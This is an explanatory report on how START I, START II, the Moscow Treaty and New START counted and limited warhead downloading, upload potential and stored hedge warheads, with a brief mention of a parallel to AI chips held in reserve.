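# Warhead downloading, upload potential and hedge stockpiles under START and New START, and the parallel with AI chips held in reserve

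## Missiles, reentry vehicles and what the treaties counted

Downloading means removing some of a missile's nuclear warheads while keeping the missile in service. Between 1991 and 2010 the United States signed four treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, first with the Soviet Union and then with Russia. The three that took effect allowed a country to meet part of its obligations by downloading missiles instead of scrapping them. A downloaded missile still has room for the removed warheads, and many of those went into storage, so the owner can put them back. The last of the four treaties, New START, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. An agreement to limit AI computing would run into a similar difficulty, because a party that switches its chips off or slows them down still owns them.

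### From the silo to the release of the warheads

The treaties dealt with "strategic" arms, broadly those of intercontinental range. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from land, usually from an underground silo or a large truck. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) launches from a tube in a submarine's hull. Both burn their fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coast. Heavy bombers make up the rest of the strategic forces.

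The American Minuteman III, an ICBM in service since 1970, was the first missile to carry multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. It can carry three warheads. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* describes the flight. Three solid-fuel stages lift the missile, each dropping away as it burns out. About three minutes after launch, small rockets slow the third stage, and a much smaller post-boost vehicle, or "bus", flies on with the payload. The bus steers to a chosen point and releases a warhead.

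To hit several targets, the bus moves onto a path from which a warhead will fall to the first target, releases one, then changes course and releases the next. This requires an engine that can stop and restart, which the Minuteman III's bus has, according to Airforce Technology's *Boeing LGM-30 Minuteman III ICBM*.

The bus releases reentry vehicles (RVs), heat-shielded cones that each carry one nuclear warhead back through the atmosphere. The RVs sit on a plate called the reentry vehicle platform, whose fittings determine how many it can hold. Penetration aids, such as decoys that confuse an enemy's radar, may surround them. A shroud covers the whole assembly early in the flight. The U.S. State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START I, groups the RVs, platform, penetration aids and shroud as the missile's "front section".

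Taking two RVs off a Minuteman III leaves the stages, the guidance system and the bus in place. Unless a treaty requires the owner to replace the platform, two of its three RV positions are empty.

The change is also invisible from outside. The missile stays in a closed silo or a submarine tube, and when it does come out, the shroud hides what is underneath. Each side watches the other with satellites and other remote sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. These can find and count silos and submarines but, as Pifer (2010) pointed out in *New START* when arguing for inspections, they cannot show how many warheads a Russian missile carries.

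Under New START, the two sides therefore exchanged lists of the number of warheads on each missile, and inspectors could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) notes that the host could cover the RVs to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. If the host declared that an object on the platform was a decoy or ballast, inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that it was not nuclear.

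### Two ways of counting

START I, signed in 1991, counted attributed warheads, a fixed number for every missile of a type, mostly without regard to what an individual missile carried. The treaty text, in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, took the numbers for existing missiles from an agreed database. For a new type, the starting point was the largest number of RVs with which the owner had flight-tested it. The rule also counted each time the bus performed a release maneuver without an RV, because a country might otherwise have used such flights to rehearse a heavier load than it admitted to.

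An attributed total is fairly easy to check. One side counts the other's launchers and multiplies by the agreed number of warheads per missile, and inspectors need only confirm that no missile carries more than that number. But the total overstates the force once a country starts removing warheads. Pifer observed that the Trident D-5, the US Navy's SLBM, counted as eight warheads under START I even though, by 2010, most and perhaps all of them carried fewer.

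Article III of the *New START Treaty* sets the number of missile warheads as the number of reentry vehicles (RVs) actually "emplaced" on deployed missiles. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the official American commentary on the treaty, adds that an RV carrying a conventional explosive counted the same as a nuclear one. Each bomber counted as one warhead, because neither side keeps bombers loaded with nuclear weapons day to day.

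In both treaties "warhead" is a unit defined by counting rules, so one arsenal can have two quite different totals that are both accurate. On 1 January 2009, for example, the United States had 5,576 attributed warheads, according to *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (Kristensen 2009) gives a total of 2,203 "operationally deployed" warheads five weeks later, under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which left each side to count by its own method.

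Empty places on downloaded missiles account for a good part of the gap of 3,373, but not all of it. START I continued to attribute warheads to some bombers and submarine tubes that the United States had converted to conventional weapons, and the two treaties counted bombers differently. *Some New START data released* (2011) reports that when New START's counting method first applied, on 5 February 2011, the American count was 1,800 and the Russian count 1,537.

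### One hundred missiles, two hundred empty places

Suppose a country has 100 missiles in 100 silos. Each missile can carry three RVs but now carries one.

| | START I method | New START method |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads charged to each missile | 3 | 1 |
| Warheads counted for the force | 300 | 100 |
| RVs actually on the missiles | 100 | 100 |
| Empty places | 200 | 200 |

The country reached this position by *downloading*, in this case by taking two RVs off each missile. The term also covers lowering the number of warheads that a treaty counts for each missile. START I allowed this for some types under strict conditions, and if the country had met them, its START I count would also have fallen to 100.

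*Uploading* is the reverse, putting additional RVs on missiles that carry fewer than they can. *Upload potential* is the number of warheads the country could add to its existing missiles, submarines and bombers without building new ones. Here it is 200 at most. It is less if the country does not have enough warheads to fill the places:

upload potential = the smaller of (empty places) and (usable warheads in storage)

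If a country's missiles have room for 200 more warheads, it can add 150 if it has 150 suitable warheads in storage, but only 200 if it has 500. A real arsenal requires a separate calculation for each missile type, since a warhead built for one missile may not fit another.

A country's *hedge* is the stored warheads it keeps usable in case a deployed type fails or the political situation worsens. Pifer used the word in this sense in 2010. The United States would reach New START's limit mainly by downloading and would, at least at first, store many of the removed warheads. Pifer estimated that if Russia cheated on a serious scale, the American military could go from 1,550 deployed warheads to perhaps more than 3,000 within months.

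That would be a *breakout*, a fast expansion beyond agreed limits. If a treaty held the invented country to 100 warheads, filling every empty place would triple its force. The country could load the extra warheads secretly, in violation of the treaty. It could withdraw first, which New START permitted on three months' notice if a party decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Or it could wait for the treaty to expire, after which loading them would break no rule.

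Now suppose the country had kept only 33 of these missiles and loaded each one fully. New START's method would give it 99 warheads, almost the same as before, but it would have no room to add more. START I's method would also give it 99, compared with 300 for the larger force, because an attributed count roughly measures what a force could carry. New START's actual count measured what a force carried at the time, which was more accurate but for that reason left out the larger force's 200 empty places.

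### Deployed and non-deployed

The treaties also separated weapons ready for use from weapons in reserve. A *deployed* missile is in an operational launcher, such as a working silo or a tube on a submarine in service. A *non-deployed* missile is in storage, under maintenance or set aside for tests.

The two methods also treated this distinction differently. If the invented country lifts ten missiles out of their silos for repair, both the missiles and the silos count as non-deployed under New START. The country must notify the other side within five days, and its warhead count drops from 100 to 90. Under START I, the ten silos would still count as full, and the total would stay at 300.

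To guard against breakout, New START limited each side to a total of 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, in addition to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, negotiators added the 800 limit during the talks to restrict how many spare launchers and bombers a side could bring into service. The treaty did not cap the number of spare missiles, but these were of limited use without launchers, and it banned systems for rapid reloading.

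The 800 limit capped the number of missiles that a country could load more heavily, but it did not restrict the empty warhead positions on each one. The Arms Control Association explains that neither START I nor New START tracked or limited a warhead once its RV came off a deployed missile. The American government knew about this gap and said in its official analysis of New START that follow-on talks with Russia should cover non-deployed warhead stockpiles, but the two countries did not conclude a follow-on treaty.

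### The treaties in order

START I took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union dissolved, and gave the parties seven years to reduce their strategic arms in three phases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) dates full implementation to 2001.

*START II* (1993) would have gone further by lowering the ceiling on attributed warheads in two phases, the second due by 1 January 2003. It would also have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, leaving both sides with single-warhead ICBMs. The treaty never entered into force, and Russia abandoned it in 2002 after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses.

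The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling on deployed warheads but had no verification provisions and no common counting rule. New START replaced it in 2011 and restored both. Both parties met the new limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the most its text allowed. Russia suspended its implementation in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

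As of December 2026 there are no negotiations on a replacement for New START. The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", which the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls useful but woefully insufficient. The same editorial urges the nuclear powers to pledge not to add warheads to the delivery systems they already have. The United States and Russia could both add warheads relatively quickly, according to *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the treaty's expiry.

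| Treaty | Signed | In force | How it counted missile warheads | Main limits for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 1994 to 5 December 2009 | Fixed number for each missile type | 6,000 attributed warheads; 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers |
| START II | 1993 | Never | Fixed number for each missile type | 3,800 to 4,250 attributed warheads in the first phase, fewer in the second |
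| Moscow Treaty | 24 May 2002 | 2003 to 5 February 2011 | Each side's own method | 2,200 deployed warheads |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 | RVs actually on deployed missiles | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |

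## How START I regulated downloading

START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, so removing warheads from some missiles did not normally lower a country's counted total. As an exception, Article III, paragraph 5 allowed each side to lower the number counted for a few missile types, under conditions that would make it harder to put warheads back quickly or in secret.

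The conditions applied only to a country that wanted its missiles counted at the lower number. START I let a missile carry fewer RVs than its charged number, but not more. A country whose missiles carried fewer could avoid the extra rules by not claiming credit, because its total still included the missing warheads. Claiming credit made room under the limit for other weapons, so a country that later put the removed warheads back could have them as well as the weapons it had added.

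The United States needed this credit. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) includes an estimate of the missiles the United States would keep under START I: 432 Tridents on submarines, 50 Peacekeepers (a ten-warhead ICBM) and 500 Minuteman IIIs. With eight warheads counted for each Trident and three for each Minuteman III, the total would be 5,456. The estimate lists 944 warheads for the Minuteman force instead of 1,500, which brings the total to exactly 4,900. Without downloading, the United States would have had to give up about three submarines' worth of Tridents, or 186 Minuteman IIIs.

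### The ceiling of 1,250 warheads

START I let each side take credit for removing up to 1,250 warheads "at any one time", according to the treaty text in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*. Only missile types that existed when the parties signed the treaty qualified. The United States could download the Minuteman III and two other types. The Soviet Union could count the SS-N-18, a submarine-launched ballistic missile it called the RSM-50, and two other types.

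Tighter limits applied to the "other" types. Together they could account for no more than 500 of the 1,250 warheads, and no missile of these types could lose more than four warheads. Once a country had downloaded two of these types, it could not download a third.

Because of the ceiling, a country that put back every warhead it had taken credit for removing would exceed its count by at most 1,250, about a fifth of the 6,000 limit. The restriction on types meant that the other side had to watch for reloading on at most three kinds of missile. The four-warhead rule prevented a country from counting a ten-warhead missile as a single-warhead one, which would have left nine places free for reloading. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), a summary of the treaty's provisions, START I also banned downloading "heavy" ICBMs, in practice the Soviet SS-18, which carried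 ten warheads.

The SS-N-18 had its own clause because the Soviet Union had downloaded it before the treaty existed. According to the American government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, the two governments agreed in December 1987 to count the missile at seven warheads. In late 1990 Soviet representatives announced that every SS-N-18 now carried three, and that they had destroyed all the platforms built for seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to Secretary of State James Baker on 30 December 1990, adding that the design of the new front ends made it impossible to carry more than three.

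The negotiators accepted the lower number but charged the four missing warheads to the Soviet allowance. Otherwise the Soviet Union could have taken credit for a further 1,250 on top of a reduction it had already made. The 1991 summary puts the charge at 896 warheads, which corresponds to 224 missiles:

4 × 224 = 896

1,250 − 896 = 354

That left 354 warheads for the two other Soviet types. The number used by the SS-N-18s depended on how many were deployed, so it would fall as the Soviet Union, and later Russia, retired them. The Senate committee's report lists 208 SS-N-18s in December 1994, which would leave 418 warheads for the other types, and gives 128 as the number expected under START I. At 128 missiles, the SS-N-18s would use 512 warheads and leave 738, but Russia could have used only 500 of those because of the limit on other types.

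On the American side, the treaty's data for September 1990 list 500 Minuteman IIIs with 1,500 warheads, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces* records. The United States could take one or two warheads off each. Taking two off all of them would use most of the allowance:

2 × 500 = 1,000

1,250 − 1,000 = 250

The United States could have used the remaining 250 to take, for example, one warhead off each of 250 Tridents. If it had taken only one warhead off each Minuteman III, it would have had 750 left, but could still have used only 500 of them on other missile types.

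The limits applied "at any one time", and the official analysis describes the 500-warhead limit as "rolling". When a country retired downloaded missiles, it recovered the credit and could download more missiles, but only of the same two types.

A separate article of the treaty barred both sides from raising the charged number again. While START I was in force, putting warheads back on missiles that had been downloaded for credit would therefore have been a violation, even if a country did it openly.

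### One loading for each base

START I barred Minuteman IIIs with different charged numbers from sharing an ICBM base, and the same rule applied to any other downloaded ICBM. SLBMs of one type had to have the same charged number on all submarines based on the same ocean.

The official analysis illustrates the ocean rule with the SS-N-23, a Soviet SLBM. All the submarines that carried it were based on one ocean, so the Soviet Union would have had to download every SS-N-23 or none. If the submarines had been split between two oceans, it could have downloaded only the missiles on one of them.

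The analysis does not state the purpose of these rules, but they would have made an inspector's work much easier. START I gave each side a quota of visits to check that missiles carried no more RVs than their charged number. If inspectors found three RVs on a Minuteman III at a base where every missile was supposed to have one, they would have found a violation. If the base also had three-warhead missiles, the host could say that this was one of them. Submarines move and may use more than one port, which is probably why their rule covered a whole ocean.

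Uniform loading also meant that a country could not download just a few missiles at each base to reach a convenient total. It had to change the loading of every missile at the base, and if it later cheated by reloading some of them, each reloaded missile would be evidence of the violation.

The United States also had to finish any downloading of the Minuteman III within seven years of the treaty's entry into force, by 5 December 2001, when START I's final limits took effect.

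### Destroying the platform

START I made reloading physically harder by requiring countries to replace the reentry vehicle platform on some downloaded missiles. For every downloaded Minuteman III, the United States had to destroy the old platform and install a new one, even if it removed only one warhead. For other missile types, the rule applied only when a country removed more than two warheads, so a Trident that went from eight warheads to six could keep a platform with eight places.

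A new platform with fittings for only one RV cannot carry two more. To load three RVs on each missile, the owner must replace each missile's platform with one that has three places. With the old platforms gone, the owner would have to manufacture hundreds of new ones before a large reload could begin.

The rule had serious weaknesses, which the official analysis describes openly. The treaty did not define "reentry vehicle platform", and the negotiators never tried to agree on exactly what a country had to destroy, so each side could decide for itself based on the design of its missile. The treaty also provided no means of verifying the destruction. Inspectors could count the RVs on a missile, but they had no right to watch the old platforms being destroyed or to check that none remained in storage.

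A government that intended to cheat could therefore have kept its old platforms with little risk. The rule was more useful against a government that obeyed the treaty until it withdrew or the treaty expired. That government would have destroyed its platforms years earlier and would have to replace them before it could reload, even though reloading was by then legal.

START I had no comparable rule for the removed warheads. A country could dismantle the RVs or store them with the weapons still inside, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis (part 2)*, another part of the American commentary.

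### Keeping new missiles from undoing the limits

A country could also have got around the limits by building new missiles. It might download its old missiles and use the room this freed under the limits for a new type with many warheads. Or it might design a new missile to hold six RVs but test it with only two, so that it would be counted at two.

START I dealt with the first possibility by capping the number of warheads counted for new types of missile. If a country downloaded an ICBM other than the Minuteman III, no new type of ICBM it built could count for more warheads than the lowest number it had claimed for a downloaded one. In the official analysis's example, a country that downloaded an ICBM to six warheads could not then deploy a new ICBM with more than six. A parallel cap applied to SLBMs. If the United States had taken the maximum of four warheads off its Trident II, every later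 type of American SLBM would have been limited to four, a serious constraint for a navy that expected to replace its missiles one day.

Downloading the Minuteman III or the SS-N-18 did not trigger the caps. If it had, reducing the Minuteman III to one warhead would have barred the United States from building any new ICBM with more than one.

The treaty counted the RVs tested on a new type of missile. To prevent undercounting, it also set a minimum count, called the 40 percent rule, based on the missile's *throw-weight*, the weight that its main stages can send toward a target. Throw-weight includes the RVs, the bus that releases them and its fuel, the guidance equipment and any decoys.

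The minimum is

0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest RV tested on that type, rounded down

and the charged number is whichever is larger, this minimum or the number of RVs tested.

The official analysis uses the example of a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms whose lightest tested RV weighs 100 kilograms. Forty percent of 1,100 is 440, and 440 ÷ 100 = 4.4, so the minimum is four. The missile counts as four even if its owner has tested it with only two RVs, but it counts as six if the owner has tested it with six.

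The 40 percent figure was a compromise. According to the same analysis, RVs take up roughly half the throw-weight of modern missiles, and a 50 percent rule would have given this missile a minimum of five warheads. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its less efficient missiles could not use half their throw-weight for RVs, and it did not want the treaty to count warheads that those missiles could not carry.

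The rule applied to new single-warhead missiles too. For a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and one 250-kilogram RV, the calculation gives 1.76, so the missile counts as carrying one warhead. If the RV weighs 150 kilograms, the calculation gives 2.93, and the missile counts as carrying two, although it has never flown with more than one. A new missile counted as carrying one warhead only if its RV took up at least about a fifth of its throw-weight, because a much lighter RV would have left room for others.

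A country could have tried to lower the minimum by testing only heavy RVs and keeping a lighter design in reserve. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered that Russia might cheat by disguising the weight of its lightest RV, but expected telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight, to do much to expose this. START I required both sides to hand over recordings of this data after each test. A country that avoided exposure by never testing the lighter RV would have had to rely on an unproven weapon.

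New types could not be downloaded, so the number of warheads charged to them could not be reduced later. If a missile had a front section of a "fundamentally new design", a joint commission would decide whether the 40 percent rule applied. Until then, the missile would count as carrying the largest number of RVs tested on it. Each side could have no more than two such types.

### How START II loosened the conditions

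Downloading was the cheapest way to comply with START II, including its ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs, but START I's conditions stood in the way, as the American plans show. The United States intended to keep 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and 336 Trident IIs with five each. Against the START I numbers, this meant removing

- 2 × 500 = 1,000 warheads from the Minuteman IIIs, and
- 3 × 336 = 1,008 warheads from the Trident IIs.

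The total of 2,008 far exceeded the ceiling of 1,250, and the Tridents alone would have accounted for twice the 500 allowed for other types.

START II therefore lifted both ceilings. It also dropped the requirement to destroy and replace platforms, a change the United States agreed to in order to save money, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. It kept the ban on putting the warheads back and the exclusion of heavy ICBMs and new types.

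Russia's problem was the SS-19, which carried six warheads. Removing four, the most START I allowed, would have left two, one more than START II allowed. In December 1992, in the last weeks of negotiation, the United States agreed to an exception. Each side could remove five warheads from up to 105 ICBMs of one type, which let Russia keep 105 of its 170 SS-19s with one warhead each. These missiles had to stay in silos that had held SS-19s when START I was signed. According to the Senate committee, a second concession let Russia convert 90 of 154 SS-18 silos to hold single-warhead missiles. Russia agreed to scrap every SS-18 missile.

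| Missile | Owner | Warheads charged before downloading | Fewest allowed by START I | Fewest allowed by START II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Peacekeeper | United States | 10 | 6 | Banned |
| Trident II | United States | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union/Russia | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union/Russia | 6 | 2 | 1, on 105 missiles |
| SS-24 | Soviet Union/Russia | 10 | 6 | Banned |
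| SS-18 | Soviet Union/Russia | 10 | 10 | Banned |

Keeping the SS-19s mattered because new missiles were expensive. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defense committee of the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, estimated that Russia would need 500 to 700 new single-warhead missiles to reach START II's limit. He put the cost, including silos and other infrastructure, at $40 billion to $50 billion. By comparison, a preliminary American estimate put the cost of implementing the whole treaty at about $202 million over eight years, including $110 million to reduce the warheads on submarines.

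The savings weakened START I's protection against reloading. The Senate committee called the SS-19 one of START II's most obvious openings for a breakout. Russia would keep the six-warhead bus on each of 105 missiles, so it could quickly restore five warheads to each, or 525 in total. The committee expected the United States to replace its own three-warhead Minuteman buses with single-warhead ones, after which it could not reload those missiles without a massive refit. START I would have required the United States to destroy the platforms on the old buses, but the committee urged the administration to keep the buses in storage in case Russia reloaded first.

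### The Russian objection

Many in the Duma thought the United States had the advantage. President Boris Yeltsin submitted START II in 1995, and the Duma did not approve it until April 2000. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) describes the dispute over downloading.

Most of the warheads on Russia's multiple-warhead ICBMs were on missiles that carried ten. Neither START I's limit of four warheads removed per missile nor the special limit of five allowed a ten-warhead missile to be reduced to one, so Russia would have to scrap the SS-24 along with the SS-18. The United States could keep the Minuteman III by removing two warheads from each missile, which would leave two empty places. Submarine missiles could keep several warheads each, which suited the United States because it had more of its force at sea.

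Critics of the treaty concluded that the United States would have much greater "reconstitution potential", their term for upload potential, than Russia. Two of them, Alexei Podberezkin and Anton Surikov, wrote in 1998 that the United States could keep 2,000 warheads from its Minuteman IIIs and Tridents in storage, ready to go back on their launchers. This is close to the 2,008 warheads that the American plans would have removed. Russia's downloaded SS-19s had room for 525 additional warheads, about a quarter as many.

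The critics had a good case on the numbers. The Senate committee was right that Russia could reload its SS-19s quickly, but it also counted on the empty warhead places on the Tridents to offset this. It judged that reloading the Tridents and returning B-1B bombers to a nuclear role would be an acceptable interim response even if Russia added 2,500 warheads.

Supporters of ratification in Moscow largely accepted that START II favored the United States, but argued that rejecting it would leave Russia worse off. Russia could not afford to replace its aging missiles, and its force might shrink to about 1,500 warheads with or without the treaty. If the treaty failed, the United States could stay at START I levels. Alexei Arbatov and Petr Romashkin proposed to correct the imbalance in a START III treaty, possibly by requiring both sides to eliminate the warheads they removed. The United States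 would then have no warheads to put back in the empty places on its missiles.

Podberezkin and Surikov replied that once the United States had an advantage, it would have little reason to negotiate it away. The proposal was never properly tested. Presidents Bill Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in 1997 that START III talks would address warhead stockpiles, but formal negotiations were to begin only when START II took effect. It never did, so START I's stricter conditions remained in force until that treaty expired.

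### What the two sides had downloaded by 2009

The SS-N-18 missile provides the clearest example of downloading. Before signing START I, the Soviet Union reported that it had finished downloading these missiles. In December 1994, Russia's 208 remaining SS-N-18s counted as 624 warheads, three each.

The United States waited much longer to claim credit for the Minuteman III. According to the Arms Control Association, the treaty data for July 2001 still listed 526 of them with three warheads each, or 1,578 in total. The deadline for downloading the Minuteman III was 5 December 2001, so any credit had to come in the next five months.

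The United States very likely took some credit, on Minuteman IIIs, Tridents or both. START data that the Acronym Institute published in 2005 show 500 Minuteman IIIs and 50 Peacekeepers still deployed. Counted in full, these missiles would have used 2,000 warheads of the 4,900 limit, leaving 2,900 for submarines. The 432 Tridents in the earlier estimate would have counted for 3,456. The United States could have met the limit only by lowering the number of warheads counted on some missiles or by removing many Tridents from the count.

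The United States also downloaded other missiles, notably the Trident II (D-5), without receiving credit under START I. It could have refilled the empty places without breaking the treaty, because the warhead count still included them.

START I expired after 15 years, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Its conditions on downloading ended with it, and New START did not restore them. All 400 deployed American ICBMs now carry a single warhead, but about half could carry three, according to FAS.

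## Downloading without a ceiling under the Moscow Treaty and New START

Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States began to take warheads out of the count without meeting any of START I's conditions, though START I was still in force. The Moscow Treaty required each side to cut its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but it did not define a warhead. The United States counted only warheads it called "operationally deployed", so a warhead left the count as soon as a crew took it off its missile. New START introduced a common counting rule in 2011, but it also let each country remove as many warheads as it liked and keep them all.

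### "Operationally deployed" warheads

President George W. Bush announced the American range in November 2001, before there was a treaty, and thought an informal agreement would be enough. Russia wanted a binding agreement modeled on START I. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia also wanted both sides to destroy the warheads they removed, since the United States could otherwise return them to its missiles fairly quickly. American negotiators replied that no earlier treaty had required this.

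In March 2002 Russia's defense minister, Sergei Ivanov, conceded that the warheads could go into storage for a time. Russia then sought rules on missiles that would keep those warheads from being redeployed. According to some reports, it proposed counting every missile as carrying the most warheads it could hold and banning downloading. A country could then have lowered its warhead count only by destroying missiles, and the remaining missiles would have had no empty places for stored warheads.

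The United States rejected this as well. It wanted to be able to put warheads back if conditions worsened and did not want to pay to destroy launchers it could use for other purposes. The Navy was converting four Trident submarines, which together had room for nearly 800 warheads, to carry conventional weapons. Two more submarines would be in overhaul at any time, and the Air Force assigned many of its bombers to conventional units. If the treaty had counted every warhead these submarines and bombers could carry, the American total would have been nearly 4,000. Russia gave way in early May, and the two presidents signed on 24 May.

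The Moscow Treaty runs to fewer than 500 words, according to the Arms Control Association. In a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *The Moscow Treaty* (2002), Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that the United States would count RVs on ICBMs in their launchers, RVs on SLBMs aboard submarines, and nuclear weapons loaded on bombers or stored at bomber bases, apart from a few spares.

The administration's official analysis, reproduced by the Arms Control Association as *Letter of Transmittal and Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty* (2002), confirms that each removed warhead would count as an American reduction, even where START I still counted it as being on the missile. *Top U.S. Military Official Highlights Moscow Treaty Benefits* (2002) reports that General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators the United States would benefit from storing these warheads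 because it was not making new ones.

The United States could take bomber weapons out of the count just by moving them from bomber bases to central storage. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists wrote in March 2010 that it had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles this way over the previous five years.

The timing of the limit weakened it further. The treaty set no interim levels, and it was due to expire on 31 December 2012, the same day as the deadline for reaching the limit. Myers pointed out that the United States could temporarily raise its number of deployed warheads before then and still comply. START I would not have prevented this, because it still counted many of the removed warheads.

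By July 2009 the United States had claimed some credit for downloading under START I. The Congressional Research Service lists Peacekeepers counted as carrying eight warheads instead of ten, and Minuteman IIIs counted as carrying between one and three. Even so, the US warhead total under START I remained far above the number actually deployed.

After the signing, General Yuriy Baluyevskiy of the Russian General Staff said that the question of stored warheads was still open and that the treaty's joint commission could take it up. The United States disagreed, and the commission never discussed it.

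### What New START left out

In April 2009, before the New START talks began, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed that the new treaty would cover "strategic offensive arms". According to the Congressional Research Service, this phrase excluded stockpiles of non-deployed warheads.

Because Article III of New START counted only mounted RVs, downloading no longer needed special permission. The treaty dropped START I's ceiling on downloading, its rule that loading be uniform at each base, and its requirement to destroy platforms. Article II left each party free to decide the composition and structure of its forces, so the Navy could take seven warheads off one Trident and none off another.

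New START also allowed reloading, which START I had barred on missiles downloaded for credit, as long as the country stayed within the overall limit. Each missile now had its own warhead count, which could go up or down. A country with 1,400 deployed warheads could put 150 back on its missiles without breaking the treaty, provided it declared them.

START I's rules for new types of missile also ended. As Pifer explained, those rules had kept a country from putting several warheads on an existing single-warhead missile, so it would have had to build a new type.

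New START tracked spare missiles but not stored warheads. Each spare missile had a declared location and a serial number in a shared database, and could spend no more than 30 days in transit between sites. The Congressional Research Service notes that a missile found anywhere else would have been evidence of a violation.

The same report attributes the looser rules to the politics of the time. The governments that negotiated START I were adversaries and wanted to close off every route for cheating, while those of 2010 cared more about openness and cooperation. Russia was also adding fewer than ten missiles a year by then, compared with the dozens the Soviet Union had built each year in the 1980s.

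### How the launcher limit restrained breakout

Under the limit of 800 launchers and bombers, a country with the full 700 deployed could keep only 100 more in reserve. If it broke out of the treaty, it could put spare missiles into those 100 launchers, but after that it would need to build more silos, submarines or mobile launchers.

This limited breakout, but a country could still add many warheads. If all 100 reserve launchers were Trident tubes, it could add 800 by loading them with missiles carrying eight warheads each. Filling the empty places on its deployed missiles would add more.

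Some critics thought that Russia might evade the limit by putting missiles on trains, because the treaty defined a mobile launcher as self-propelled and a rail car needs a locomotive. The Congressional Research Service concluded that rail-based launchers would still count, since the treaty covered all ICBM launchers and defined them broadly enough to include one on a rail car.

Article V of New START also banned converting ICBM silos to hold missile defense interceptors and interceptor silos to hold ICBMs, except for five silos in California that the United States had already converted. Russia had feared that the United States would put ICBMs into interceptor silos, or convert ICBM silos to hold interceptors and then quickly change them back.

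The parties also agreed not to produce, test or deploy systems designed for "rapid reload". This meant putting another missile into an empty launcher, so the ban did not prevent adding warheads to a missile, such as a Minuteman III with two empty places. New START did not define the term, but the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives it roughly the meaning it had in START I, reloading a silo in under 12 hours or a mobile launcher in under four. New START extended the idea to submarines. Both governments considered rapid reload unlikely, which made it easy to rule out.

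### How the United States complied

In February 2011 the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers, and 1,124 launchers and bombers in all. To meet the three limits it had to remove

- 1,800 − 1,550 = 250 warheads,
- 882 − 700 = 182 deployed missiles and bombers, and
- 1,124 − 800 = 324 launchers and bombers overall.

The surplus launchers included 50 Peacekeeper silos, empty since 2005, and 50 Minuteman III silos, empty since 2008. START I would have required the Air Force to blow up the silos or dig them out, but New START allowed it to fill them with gravel, which it planned to finish by 2017.

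The Pentagon's plan of April 2014, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, used the whole launcher allowance:

| | Deployed | Non-deployed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III silos | 400 | 54 | 454 |
| Trident tubes | 240 | 40 | 280 |
| Bombers | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| Total | 700 | 100 | 800 |

The Air Force finished reducing its Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each by 2015. The final reductions removed few warheads because the Air Force had already downloaded most of the missiles. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 450 missiles carried about 500 warheads in 2010.

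The Air Force then took 50 missiles out of service but kept their silos, which could take missiles again, unlike the 100 silos it was to fill with gravel. Those 50 make up most of the 54 non-deployed silos in the table, and the other four were for tests. Several members of Congress had wanted to keep all 450 operational silos and objected even to an environmental study of closing some. Congress held back half the study's funding until the Pentagon submitted its plan.

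The Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 tubes in total. Under START I, it would have had to cut out a submarine's entire missile section to stop its tubes from counting under the treaty. New START let it disable individual tubes and leave them in place next to tubes that still held missiles. The Air Force also converted 30 operational B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

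Russia doubted that these changes were permanent. In February 2018 its foreign ministry complained that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were unable to return to nuclear use. The treaty entitled Russia to see the methods demonstrated but not to veto them. The dispute was still unresolved when Russia agreed to extend the treaty in 2021.

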